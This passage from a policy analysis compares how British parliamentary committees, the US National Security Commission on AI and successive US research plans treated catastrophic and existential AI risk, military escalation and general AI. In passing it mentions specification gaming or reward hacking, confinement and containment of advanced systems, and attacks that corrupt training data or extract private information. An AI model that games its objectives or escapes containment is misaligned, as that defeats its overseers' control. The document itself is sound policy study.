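Some members compared their approach with the work of Mary Warnock, whose committee settled the ethics of fertility treatment and embryo research in the 1980s, which prepared the way for a specialist regulator. Ridley had asked Bostrom whether Britain could gain a similar advantage in AI by settling the ethics first. Bostrom answered "Not exactly". He said that nobody could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, but that Britain might still occupy the moral high ground. In *Superintelligent AI*, a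 Lords debate about an international moratorium on developing such systems, Clement-Jones (2026) recalled that his committee had recommended the Warnock approach and said that "sadly it has not been followed".

The committee also asked the government to convene a global summit with AI organisations backed by other leading countries, to establish international norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI. Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the committee made its 2018 proposal to spread its ethical principles and give Britain a leading role, not out of fear of human extinction.

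### Liability, and the European Parliament's resolution

In its discussion of legal liability, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence summarised the European Parliament's work on robotics in two paragraphs. It had learned of this work from euRobotics, an industry and research association. The parliament's legal affairs committee had set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, and the full parliament adopted the resulting report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. The parliament wanted common European rules, both to exploit the economic potential of robots and to guarantee a standard level of safety and security.

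It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU law, for legislation to clarify who is liable for accidents, especially those involving driverless cars. It also asked for compulsory insurance, with an additional fund to compensate victims. Its most unusual request was that the Commission consider giving robots a legal status of their own, so that courts could establish who was liable for the damage they caused.

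British witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed new liability law. Courts often ask whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the law firm Kemp Little said that AI undermined this test because people may be unable to tell how a system reached its decision. Chris Reed, a law professor, saw less difficulty. He said that law applies to people and how they use technology, so somebody would always be responsible for using the algorithm. Karen Yeung of King's College London agreed that courts would find a solution, but pointed out that by then "somebody will have been harmed already".

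Yeung's objection grows stronger as the harm gets larger. Liability gives firms a reason to be careful by making them pay for damage. Insurers can cover car crashes because crashes are frequent and each costs a limited sum. No insurer could pay for millions of deaths, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate. The Lords committee did not pursue the argument that far, but it asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to consider whether existing legislation was adequate.

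### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The government replied in June 2018. Clement-Jones gave it a "mixed scorecard" when he opened the November debate. Ministers had accepted the need for an ethical approach and appointed a chair for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on governing data and AI. They had also committed to a national retraining scheme. But the Ministry of Defence kept its own definition of autonomous weapons, which Clement-Jones found "deeply worrying". Browne said the government had chosen to wait for the international experts, and that he did not expect their discussions ever to end.

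In the debate, Clement-Jones said his committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but did not share the blind optimism of others either. The evidence had led members to believe that people could avoid the risks or reduce their impact. The Bishop of Oxford said that conscious machines, killer robots and general AI had at first kept him awake at night. He now thought those risks were probably more than a generation away, and lost sleep instead over the existing uses of AI in politics, work and commerce. His picture of AI had changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collects data.

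Two peers from outside the committee raised concerns closer to those of safety researchers. Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former defence secretary, said that nobody could predict with certainty what AI systems would do in all circumstances. He also described "specification gaming", the fault that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had called reward hacking. Reid wanted every system to have a responsible human controller and a record of who had specified, written and tested its software. The Earl of Erroll warned that machines were more likely to game the rules as people gave them more control.

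In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer who helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, spoke mostly about jobs, privacy, cybercrime and the care of old people. He discussed machines that might rival humans only towards the end. He said that computers learn from millions of examples, and that real human life would be too slow for them to learn from. If machines ever overcame that barrier, their much faster thoughts and reactions "could then give them advantages over us". He observed that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had reached its goal years before its makers expected, and that DeepMind's staff had become more bullish as a result. But he also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Like Bostrom, Rees did not mention extinction,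 and he praised the report as timely and balanced.

Lord Henley, the minister who replied, quoted Rees's remark that it would be rash to predict the next twenty years, and took it as a reason to prepare for a range of possibilities. He did not say whether these included superintelligence. He offered only to continue discussions about weapons. He also warned against regulating too early, recalling the law that once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car.

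### The Lords report and the five questions

1. The committee named superintelligence but not the harm it might do. In its summary it mentioned machines that would far surpass human abilities, and elsewhere it passed on the view that they were a remote threat. It did not explain in either place what people feared from them.
2. It gave neither a probability nor a date. "Remote" and "little to no progress" were as close as it came, and the Bishop of Oxford's estimate of more than a generation was his own.
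3. It described misuse in some detail, from automated spear phishing to doctored road signs. It gave no comparable account of how a superintelligent system might escape control.
4. None of its main proposals depended on catastrophic or existential risk. Fraud and hacking are reason enough to make researchers think about misuse, and a country could want a code of ethics, a clear definition of autonomous weapons or a global summit without believing that AI might end civilisation.
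5. Its evidence was broad on everyday uses of AI and thin on general AI. One submission supported the claim about progress, and two supported the claim that superintelligence was a distraction. The committee had a submission with a section on catastrophic risk, and had Bostrom in the room, but it asked him about the next ten years.

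## What dangers did the US National Security Commission on AI put first in 2021?

NSCAI thought the risks of AI were urgent and expected most of them to come from rival countries. Three years earlier, the House of Lords committee had thought the real risks were mundane. NSCAI most feared that China would overtake the United States. The commissioners wrote in the executive summary of their *Final Report* (2021) that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They thought China could lead the world in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change".

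### Falling behind China

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wanted countries to work together towards goals such as new vaccines, but said America "must win" the AI competition with China. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, called it a modest down payment, and expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. They also worried about computer chips, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the advanced ones. The executive summary set targets of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips and making the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025.

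NSCAI's evidence about China was less independent than a reader might expect. Its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that China was already America's equal in some areas of AI and ahead in some applications, citing an article that Schmidt had co-written. The draft cited an index of countries by Tortoise Media, a news company, for its forecast that China could take the lead within a decade.

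If coming second is the worst outcome, delay is dangerous. In the draft, NSCAI argued that delaying AI adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", who might have to fight a modern enemy with old tools. It also borrowed a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry", because it did not want agencies to be careless.

The same priority shaped its case for safety. According to the executive summary, if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. This is a good reason to test ordinary equipment but a weaker reason to guard against rare disasters, because a system may win everyone's trust by working on ninety-nine missions and then fail disastrously on the hundredth.

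### General AI as a goal

The draft has one paragraph on general AI, in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence in Context". NSCAI wrote that existing systems had deep but narrow skills and lacked people's ability to learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another and draw on a large store of common sense. Researchers disagreed about whether a few breakthroughs would give machines these abilities or whether AI would become more general gradually. The commission said that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that more general AI would have an enormous economic, social and security impact. It concluded that the United States should not shy away from "studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like capabilities. The final version of the chapter has a panel with the same title and opening sentence.

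The White House had at least mentioned extinction in 2016, but the paragraph in the draft does not describe what might go wrong. The commission wanted the country to help build a technology that its 2019 report had set aside.

The draft cites no source for "decades away", although the same chapter warns that AI is hard to forecast. It cites two online lists of companies as evidence that some were pursuing general AI, and one of the lists is headed "Top 4 AI companies".

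### How AI-enabled weapons could start a war by accident

The commission treated military accidents much more seriously. The fourth chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes several ways a conflict could escalate without anyone wanting it to.

- System failure: a weapon does not work as its makers intended, perhaps because they tested it badly.
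- Untested interactions: two weapons that behave well separately meet on the battlefield and behave in ways nobody foresaw. Enemies cannot easily prevent this, since they do not test their weapons together.
- Misperception: a person or a machine misreads a signal or an action.
- Speed: automation makes fighting faster, which leaves less time and room to calm a crisis.

These causes can combine. For example, a patrol drone might misclassify a ship's turn as an attack and fire. The ship's automatic defences might then fire back, and other machines might start firing before either government knows what has happened.

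The chapter cites no study for this list, though the commission had received some relevant evidence. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), submitted jointly to the commission by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, cited a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The speed of autonomous systems in the game led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame shows that people can make such a mistake, but not how often they would make it in a real crisis.

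NSCAI also recognised that competition could make accidents more likely. Countries might rush untested weapons into service, or favour designs that react so fast they leave people little time to oversee them. It expected this mainly from Russia and China. Russia had sent poorly performing robotic ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and a Chinese company was advertising the Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. Neither country had published anything like the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The lack of a published policy is a reason to worry, but it does not prove that either country skips such checks.

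The three organisations had the same worry about the United States, fearing that political and military incentives would lead the Defense Department to put speed before safety. They quoted the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, who expected complex and opaque technologies to "produce accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". The commission answered in Chapter 4 that existing American procedures were good enough to ensure safe and lawful weapons.

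### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commission's first recommendation in Chapter 4 was for the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This was already American policy. The commission wanted Russia and China to make the same promise, and proposed an international pressure campaign if they refused. It cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand", a system to automate nuclear launch authorisation. In unofficial talks, Chinese representatives had hesitated to say that their government would make that promise.

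Nobody could verify these promises, but the commission thought they might still help, because countries that trust others not to build risky launch systems have less reason to build their own. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, which is strictly a different kind of problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when the other keeps its word, so a promise that nobody can check is worth little. Here, each side would prefer not to build such systems as long as the other doesn't either, so a promise can help. In an endnote, the commission admitted that a pledge would probably not sway any leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

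The pledge covers the order to launch but not the information behind it. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning and with checking sensors against each other, which it hoped would reduce false alarms. If such a system wrongly reported an attack, a president with minutes to decide might order a launch without breaking the pledge.

Other recommendations were meant to slow down a crisis. The commission wanted the United States to discuss AI in its existing security talks with Russia and to set up similar talks with China. These might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent the systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a human intervened.

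The commission also asked for research on ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons. The United States could share these with Russia and China, as it had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission wrote that this might prevent "loss of control" of some weapons. It used the term only for particular weapons that the wrong people might seize or that might escalate a conflict by accident. It was unsure whether anyone could design such a lock for AI without also making the weapon much more effective.

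### Why the commission rejected a ban

NSCAI opposed a global treaty against AI-enabled and autonomous weapons for three main reasons. First, countries had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and a loose one might restrict weapons that America already had. Second, to verify compliance, inspectors would need to read the code inside a weapon at short notice, and no country would want to reveal it. Third, the commission expected Russia and China to make empty promises, while the United States and its allies would come under pressure to comply. If only the allies signed, their forces might find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

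The commission also argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful. International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian deaths that are excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. The commission cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians. Software that recognises targets more accurately could prevent some of these casualties.

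A human would have to authorise an attack and remain accountable for it, but not approve every step. A weapon operating for a long time in a city would need more frequent approval than one underwater, where fewer things change and fewer people are at risk. The commission thought that requiring approval at each step might lead commanders to choose unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

The three organisations noted that legal and technical experts had questioned whether autonomous weapons could be reliable without meaningful human control, and cited a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The commission said only that weapons could comply with the law if they were "properly designed and tested". This leaves the question open, because critics doubt that testing can establish how a weapon will behave among real civilians and enemies. The commission's own warning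 about untested interactions partly supports that doubt.

The commission also wrote that the Red Cross had praised the strength and transparency of American procedures for reviewing weapons. But the passage it quoted lists the United States among eight countries that had such procedures and had shared the documents. The passage comes from a guide published in 2006, long before the weapons in dispute.

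The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which evaluates countries' AI policies, wrote to the commission to object to its decision against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It also complained that the commission had left it to others to update American law. CAIDP said its review of national policies strongly indicated that democratic countries supported limits on these weapons. The commission had noted in an endnote that no country with a mutual defence agreement with the United States had expressed support for a treaty banning them. Both claims can be true, since a government may support limits and still oppose a ban.

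The commission's reasons are more convincing against a ban on every weapon that uses AI than against a narrower rule, such as a ban on machines that hunt people in cities, which would be easier to define. The commission did accept that countries might one day regulate specific types of weapon if they could verify compliance. It asked the Defense and Energy departments to look for ways to do this, such as tamper-proof records of a weapon's actions that inspectors could check when they suspected a breach.

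### Cyberattacks and biological threats

In its 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that hackers already had AI-enabled tools and malware that mutates, which makes it harder to detect, whereas Mark Briers, a witness to the Lords committee, had seen no sign of AI in malicious software by 2017. NSCAI also expected adversaries to use AI to find weak points in people, society and critical infrastructure. The final executive summary described the attacks so far as limited but also as "the tip of the iceberg".

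The commission's remedy was more AI, because it argued that human operators could not keep up with automated cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles. It called defence without AI "an invitation to disaster". In Chapter 4, it also warned that automation leaves less time to calm a crisis. If both claims are correct, a country has to accept some risk of accidental war to defend itself. The commission's main proposal for reducing that risk was to hold talks with Russia and China.

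The executive summary stresses stolen data, disinformation and interference in democracy, which are far less deadly than an attack on a power grid or a hospital network could be.

Biological weapons could kill far more people. The executive summary has one sentence on biosecurity, which says it "must become a top-tier priority in national security policy". The commission came to the subject late. In September 2020, the three organisations pointed out that its first two reports had not covered epidemics, although COVID-19 had by then killed more than 200,000 Americans. They quoted the commission's executive director, who had written that it took "no leap of imagination" to foresee an even more catastrophic threat from a pathogen engineered as a weapon. They had asked for the later emphasis on biosecurity, but the pandemic alone could explain it.

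### What the three organisations asked for

The joint comment contained sixteen requests. Its main argument was that competition with other great powers should not be the only concern of American security policy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence accepted that the country should invest in AI and try to keep its lead, but warned that pursuing an advantage could "drive reckless innovation".

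The table lists each request next to its closest match in the executive summary or Chapter 4. A request without a match there may have one in another chapter or in the detailed plans attached to the report.

| Request | Closest match |
|---|---|
| National Security Council staff to coordinate AI policy | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president |
| An executive order on autonomous weapons, and a study of possible limits, including a ban | A public statement on nuclear weapons; opposition to a ban |
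| More money for AI research on pandemics and climate change | Biosecurity as a top priority; both problems named as reasons to seek AI solutions, without a sum |
| Incentives in the Defense Department to put safety before speed | Better testing and senior officials for responsible AI, alongside faster adoption |
| Emergency contacts, rules for calming a crisis, and human oversight of highly destructive weapons | Human authorisation of nuclear use, tripwires and an incidents agreement |
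| A specific, documented use for each AI system before development | None, though human approval should vary with the setting |
| AI safety standards in military purchasing | Standards for weapons, agreed with allies; more agile purchasing |
| Talks on AI safety with allies and rivals | Talks with Russia and China; joint work with allies |
| Support for non-governmental forums | None |
| Technical advice on AI safety for countries that receive US aid | Wider adoption of digital technology abroad, without safety advice |
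| Revision of AI rules at least twice a year | Regular meetings of military lawyers; an existing annual review of the weapons directive |
| An expert body on AI ethics | A task force on privacy and civil liberties |
| More attention to AI, including general AI, in official forecasts | More scientific intelligence and continued study of distant technologies |
| More money for research on AI safety and ethics | Research on AI security and reliability, without a sum |
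| Training in AI safety and ethics | A digital academy, without mention of ethics training |
| Testing for unlikely but catastrophic failures | More testing, without mention of unlikely failures |

The commission's recommendations came closest to the joint comment's requests on talks with rivals and human control of nuclear weapons. They were further from the requests that might have slowed the American military, such as putting safety before speed. The joint comment may have had little influence even on the closest matches. Human control of nuclear weapons was already policy, and for the incidents agreement the commission cited Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had written about the idea for a think tank.

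The organisations themselves asked for little on general AI. They gave it one sentence, in their request about forecasts, where they wrote that its possible arrival "in coming years or decades" deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They mentioned in passing that a system's objectives might not match human goals, but none of their requests refers to human extinction. Perhaps they thought a commission concerned with defence would listen more readily to arguments about accidents and war.

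### The commission's report and the five questions

1. It named a catastrophic risk. Chapter 4 warns that risky command systems might "inadvertently trigger massive nuclear escalation". The draft's passage on general AI mentions neither extinction nor a permanent loss of human control.
2. It gave no probability of an accidental war. It put breakthroughs in general AI decades away and said China might take the lead in AI within ten years.
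3. It described in outline how machines might escalate a war, from system failure to the loss of time for diplomacy. It offered no similar account of how general AI might do harm.
4. Several recommendations depended on the risk of escalation. Without it, there would be little reason for the nuclear pledge, the tripwires or an incidents agreement. The two earlier reports had hardly any recommendations of this kind. None of the commission's proposals in Chapter 4 depended on general AI.
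5. It relied on government policy documents, think-tank studies and press reports for its account of weapons, and on no cited study for the causes of accidental escalation. A letter in NSCAI's *Final Report* also records that nearly all its partners agreed on three points: AI was enormously powerful, investment was urgent, and democratic principles should guide its use.

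## How did later US and British documents differ?

From 2023, American and British documents treated catastrophic AI risk more seriously than the baseline reports had, but part of the change did not last. American officials named existential risk in their 2023 research plan. Two years later, a new administration asked the public how to rewrite that plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. In Britain, a House of Lords committee defined catastrophic risk in a 2024 report and asked for compulsory safety tests, but it also called fears about human extinction exaggerated.

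The fairest comparisons are between documents of the same kind, such as successive editions of one plan, which have the same job.

### The American research plan, 2016 to 2023

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets out the research that federal agencies should support, is the best series for this comparison. The Obama administration launched it, and the Trump and Biden administrations each revised it. The think tank ITIF observed in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in power. Changes between editions may therefore be due as much to a new administration as to new evidence about AI.

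NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published the first edition of its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the White House report of October 2016. One paragraph covers long-term safety and "value-alignment", which means giving a system goals that match people's. The plan says AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without a human programmer. The White House report had described the same process sceptically in its account of an intelligence explosion. The plan called for research on four safeguards.

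- Self-monitoring: part of the system checks that its behaviour is still consistent with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement: people keep the system closed off while they evaluate it, so that it cannot get out before they know whether it is safe.
- Value learning: the system infers what its users want, so that less depends on a programmer writing every goal down correctly.
- Stable values: researchers prove that the system's values will survive when it rewrites itself.

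The fourth safeguard concerns systems that rewrite their own code. For example, a system that has to run a power grid cheaply and safely might rewrite its code to work faster, and the new version might keep the goal of low cost but lose the goal of safety. Researchers would want a proof in advance that no rewrite could remove the safety goal.

The White House report mentioned human extinction but did not ask for any specific research to prevent it. The plan asked for specific research, but its paragraph on long-term safety did not describe what might happen without that research. The closest it came was a footnote in the same chapter that cited a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The plan also listed "goal misspecification" among four general causes of unsafe behaviour, because a programmer may fail to translate what people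 want into instructions. MIRI had made this point in its submission to the White House that summer.

The plan also promoted general AI. It said that most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away, and that reaching it would take a long, sustained research effort. It treated general AI as a national goal and its safety as one of many research topics.

Trump's first administration kept all these passages. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) repeats word for word the paragraph on self-improvement and the estimate that general AI was decades away. It adds new material at the start of each chapter. In the safety chapter, most of this material concerns attackers, who can make an AI system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". They can alter a picture so that the system misreads it, corrupt the data it learns from, or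 question a finished system until it gives away private information. The plan acknowledges that technical solutions "remain elusive".

One addition, which looked further ahead, called for methods for the "containment" of AI, and ways to test the safety of "increasingly powerful systems", that would keep up as AI became more capable. The update also lists safety and security work that agencies had started since 2016, but none of it concerns confinement, value learning or self-modification. Research agencies for the intelligence services and the Defense Department had begun three programmes to counter attacks on AI systems. The Transportation Department had published guidance on automated vehicles, and the Defense Department had committed itself to leading in military ethics and AI safety. The list may not be complete, but it suggests that agencies acted on the nearer-term problems first.

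The Biden administration rewrote the chapter for the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, published in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The update said that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", and that this might arise through self-modifying AI or in some other way. The paragraphs on long-term safety in the 2016 and 2019 versions contained no such phrase.

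They named two more long-term risks. One was that AI might become so entangled with daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can yet predict. The other was specification gaming, or reward hacking. This was an odd choice for the list, since the White House had treated it in 2016 as a practical problem for people building robots.

The 2023 edition has the plainest statement on existential risk in the series, but the vaguest research programme for dealing with it. It cites no source for that statement and adds only that these risks are difficult to quantify and need more research. It also removes the four safeguards. In the rest of the chapter, it calls for better ways to test large systems made of many parts, mathematical methods for checking that software behaves as intended, and protection against attackers. It mentions measures of "goal alignment" once, in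 a list of open questions about security.

Officials may have left out the 2016 list of safeguards simply because they thought it was out of date. Those safeguards suited a machine that edits its own code, whereas developers improve large language models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. But officials could have replaced the list with a new one, because confinement and value learning apply to language models too.

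The edition also treated general AI differently. The old section contrasted narrow systems such as AlphaGo with a distant general AI, while the new one describes foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and adapt to many kinds of work. It gives GPT-4 as an example and says such systems have skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It drops the earlier estimate that general AI was decades away and does not offer another.

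The 2023 edition still called for more general systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had urged "caution" in the first of the fifteen proposals in its *Recommendations to OSTP*, which concerned long-term research that could produce general-purpose or human-like AI. The 2023 edition dropped the section on human-like AI, in which earlier editions had promoted systems that learn from a few examples and explain themselves. Its section on general-purpose AI says that designers would need to build in "appropriate safeguards".

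The 2023 edition included one idea that might have slowed some research. It suggested studying review boards, like those that approve medical experiments, which could steer researchers away from questions that carry a risk of harm and have no clear benefit. It listed this idea under social and ethical risks, did not connect it to AGI, and left regulation to other federal documents.

### The plan to replace it

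In April 2025, Trump's second administration began work on a new edition of the 2023 plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on behalf of OSTP, asked how the plan "can be rewritten" to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The public had until 29 May to answer, and the responses are in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*.

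The request lists about a dozen examples of research that the government might favour. One covers standards, security and reliability, and another covers systems that stay robust when conditions change. None mentions existential risk or long-term safety. Officials said the examples were not exhaustive, so someone could still have proposed safety research. Their main argument was that federal money should go to work that industry neglects because it brings no quick commercial return, which would have supported such a proposal. The White House had used the same argument for basic research in 2016.

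ITIF's first recommendation was to make "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research. ITIF welcomed the chance to refocus the plan and wanted the plan to serve the administration's pledge to make AI work for the American people.

| Document | Long-term safety | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 edition | Self-improving software, with four safeguards to research | Decades away, and a goal |
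| 2019 edition | The same text, plus methods to contain and test more powerful systems | The same text |
| 2023 edition | Existential risk from AGI, with no specific safeguards | No date; general-purpose AI still a goal |
| 2025 request for comments | No mention, though it includes security and reliability | No mention; AI that can reason, adapt and act is a possible priority |

Concern about the long term became more explicit between 2019 and 2023, then disappeared from the government's stated aims for the plan. The request was two pages long and the editions were full documents, so an omission from the request is weaker evidence than an omission from a finished plan would be. The change in purpose is clearer, because in 2023 officials opened their summary by writing that the country must first manage AI's risks in order to seize its opportunities.

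### Two Lords committees, six years apart

The British parliament has no equivalent of the research plan, but the House of Lords has returned to AI several times. In December 2020 its Liaison Committee followed up the 2018 report with *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, which dealt with public trust, skills, ethics and coordination between departments. Neither that report nor *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) was mainly about dangerous AI. The second, from a different Lords committee, examined how well the government planned for rare and severe events of every kind. Lord Rees, who had spoken in the 2018 debate, was a member of that committee.

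The closest match for the 2018 report is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The 2018 committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were out of proportion, but the 2024 committee wrote that the world faced "an inflection point" and expected changes comparable to the invention of the internet. It also thought models far better than the existing ones were possible within three years.

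The later committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge. His written submission was the only source the 2018 committee cited for its claim of "little to no progress" towards general AI. Advisers do not decide a committee's conclusions, but the members had not sought out someone with a record of raising alarm about AI.

The 2024 committee defined catastrophic risk as the risk of an event causing more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought such an event was not likely within three years but said the possibility "cannot be ruled out", especially as developers released the next generation of models. The 2018 committee had not defined catastrophic risk or said how likely it was.

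The threshold for catastrophic risk is low. An AI-assisted attack that killed 1,500 people and cost the country £30 billion would meet it, though a serious pandemic kills far more people. The statement that catastrophic risk "cannot be ruled out" therefore does not necessarily mean that the end of civilisation is possible. The low threshold lets officials plan for such events with methods they already use for floods and terrorist attacks.

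The Lords committee was more worried about the lack of warning. It found that nobody had agreed which signs would show that a catastrophe was becoming more likely, and called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. In 2016 the White House had wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI progress, whereas the committee wanted indicators of danger, which a narrower or less capable system might also trigger.

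The members also asked for compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. They thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies, because the government would then be unable to respond if a model suddenly showed dangerous abilities. Unlike the main proposals in 2018, this recommendation depended mostly on the risk of catastrophe.

The 2024 committee was much less sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life. It called these concerns "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. It considered it almost certain that no such threat would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within a decade. The 2018 committee had attributed a similar view to witnesses rather than stating it as its own.

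Those forecasts run only to about 2034. A danger that is very unlikely before then might still be serious afterwards, so the forecasts alone cannot show that people are exaggerating it. The members had also set out to study the next three years, so the inquiry's terms steered them towards near-term problems.

The committee also said that ministers had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and asked them to pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms. For example, criminals could already use language models to make fraud, hacking and disinformation cheaper. In early 2024 the Lords were therefore more concerned about catastrophe than they had been in 2018, but less concerned than the government.

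The committee was cautious partly because it was suspicious of companies. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep their models closed and sell access. Each group was seeking rules that would favour it, and the committee feared that regulators might end up serving one of them. It accepted that open models were a problem because dangerous abilities could spread beyond anyone's control once people had copies. But closed models could leave a few firms with too much power, so it asked the government to review the security question quickly without choosing a side.

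The 2024 committee, like the minister who answered the 2018 debate, used the red flag law as a warning against hasty rules, but it also gave an example of rules that came too late. It wrote that the seat belt was invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry in July 2023, and the House debated the results in November 2024. One peer accepted that language models would bring great benefits but was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of serious regulation outside the European Union, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

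### The Commons puts existential risk on a list

The House of Commons went further than the Lords on existential risk but did not endorse the fear. Its Science and Technology Committee had published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, the same month as the White House report. The committee described existing AI as narrow and focused on testing, transparency, bias, privacy and legal responsibility. It wanted a standing commission, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine AI's social, ethical and legal effects.

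The committee's successor returned to the subject in *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence: Interim Report* (2023), which listed twelve challenges for the government, the last of them existential. The members wrote that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was possible, the government should provide protections for national security. They did not estimate the likelihood or judge whether those people were right. The list put human extinction beside copyright and access to data, so readers could not tell from it how much the committee worried about each.

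In its final report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee said that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that the government should not ignore it. The committee wanted most policy and regulation to deal with present harms. The Lords had taken a similar but stronger position four months earlier, calling the concern exaggerated.

The British government had set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In its final report, the committee expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had agreed to let the institute examine their models before release but had not done so. It asked the next government to name any company that refused. The committee's predecessor could not have made such a request in 2016, because no government body was then testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

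### What Congress asked for after 2021

Congress created NSCAI in 2018 to get advice on how to advance AI. In 2022, however, it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the government to assess the greatest threats to humanity, including expert estimates of their likelihood and consequences over the next thirty years. Researchers at the RAND Corporation did this assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024).

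RAND compared AI with five other hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it reviewed published studies and judged how likely the hazard was, how harmful it would be, and how good the evidence was. This method works best for natural hazards, because astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, and geologists can date old eruptions. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

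The researchers therefore described the risk from AI without a firm probability. They thought AI could make several other hazards worse, for instance by helping people create a pathogen or destabilising relations between nuclear powers. It might also damage governments, economies and infrastructure, and in the worst case leave humans without power over their own affairs. NSCAI's draft passage on general AI had not mentioned this last danger.

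Some of this difference comes from the mandates. Congress had told RAND's sponsors to look for catastrophic risks, so RAND had to discuss them, just as NSCAI had to discuss competitiveness. The law itself is better evidence of a change than RAND's report, because it shows that Congress now wanted to know about threats to human survival. But the law covered far more than AI, and after COVID-19 its supporters may have been thinking mainly of pandemics.

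Within weeks, Congress received very different advice from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose outlook was much closer to NSCAI's. The commission reports to Congress every year on the security effects of America's relationship with China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* was a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

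The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to superintelligence. In 2021 NSCAI had said the US should work towards more human-like AI, but expected breakthroughs to take decades. By 2024 the China commission was treating AGI as a race that China might soon win. It attached no safety condition to its recommendation.

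In their 2024 documents, RAND and the China commission both argued that Congress should take very powerful AI seriously. RAND counted the technology itself among the threats, while the commission feared that a rival would get it first. The 2024 documents therefore don't show a simple shift toward caution among American advisers after language models appeared.

### The American position in 2025 and 2026

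Trump's second administration sided with those who feared falling behind. The web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that the United States will win. The three parts of the July 2025 plan cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

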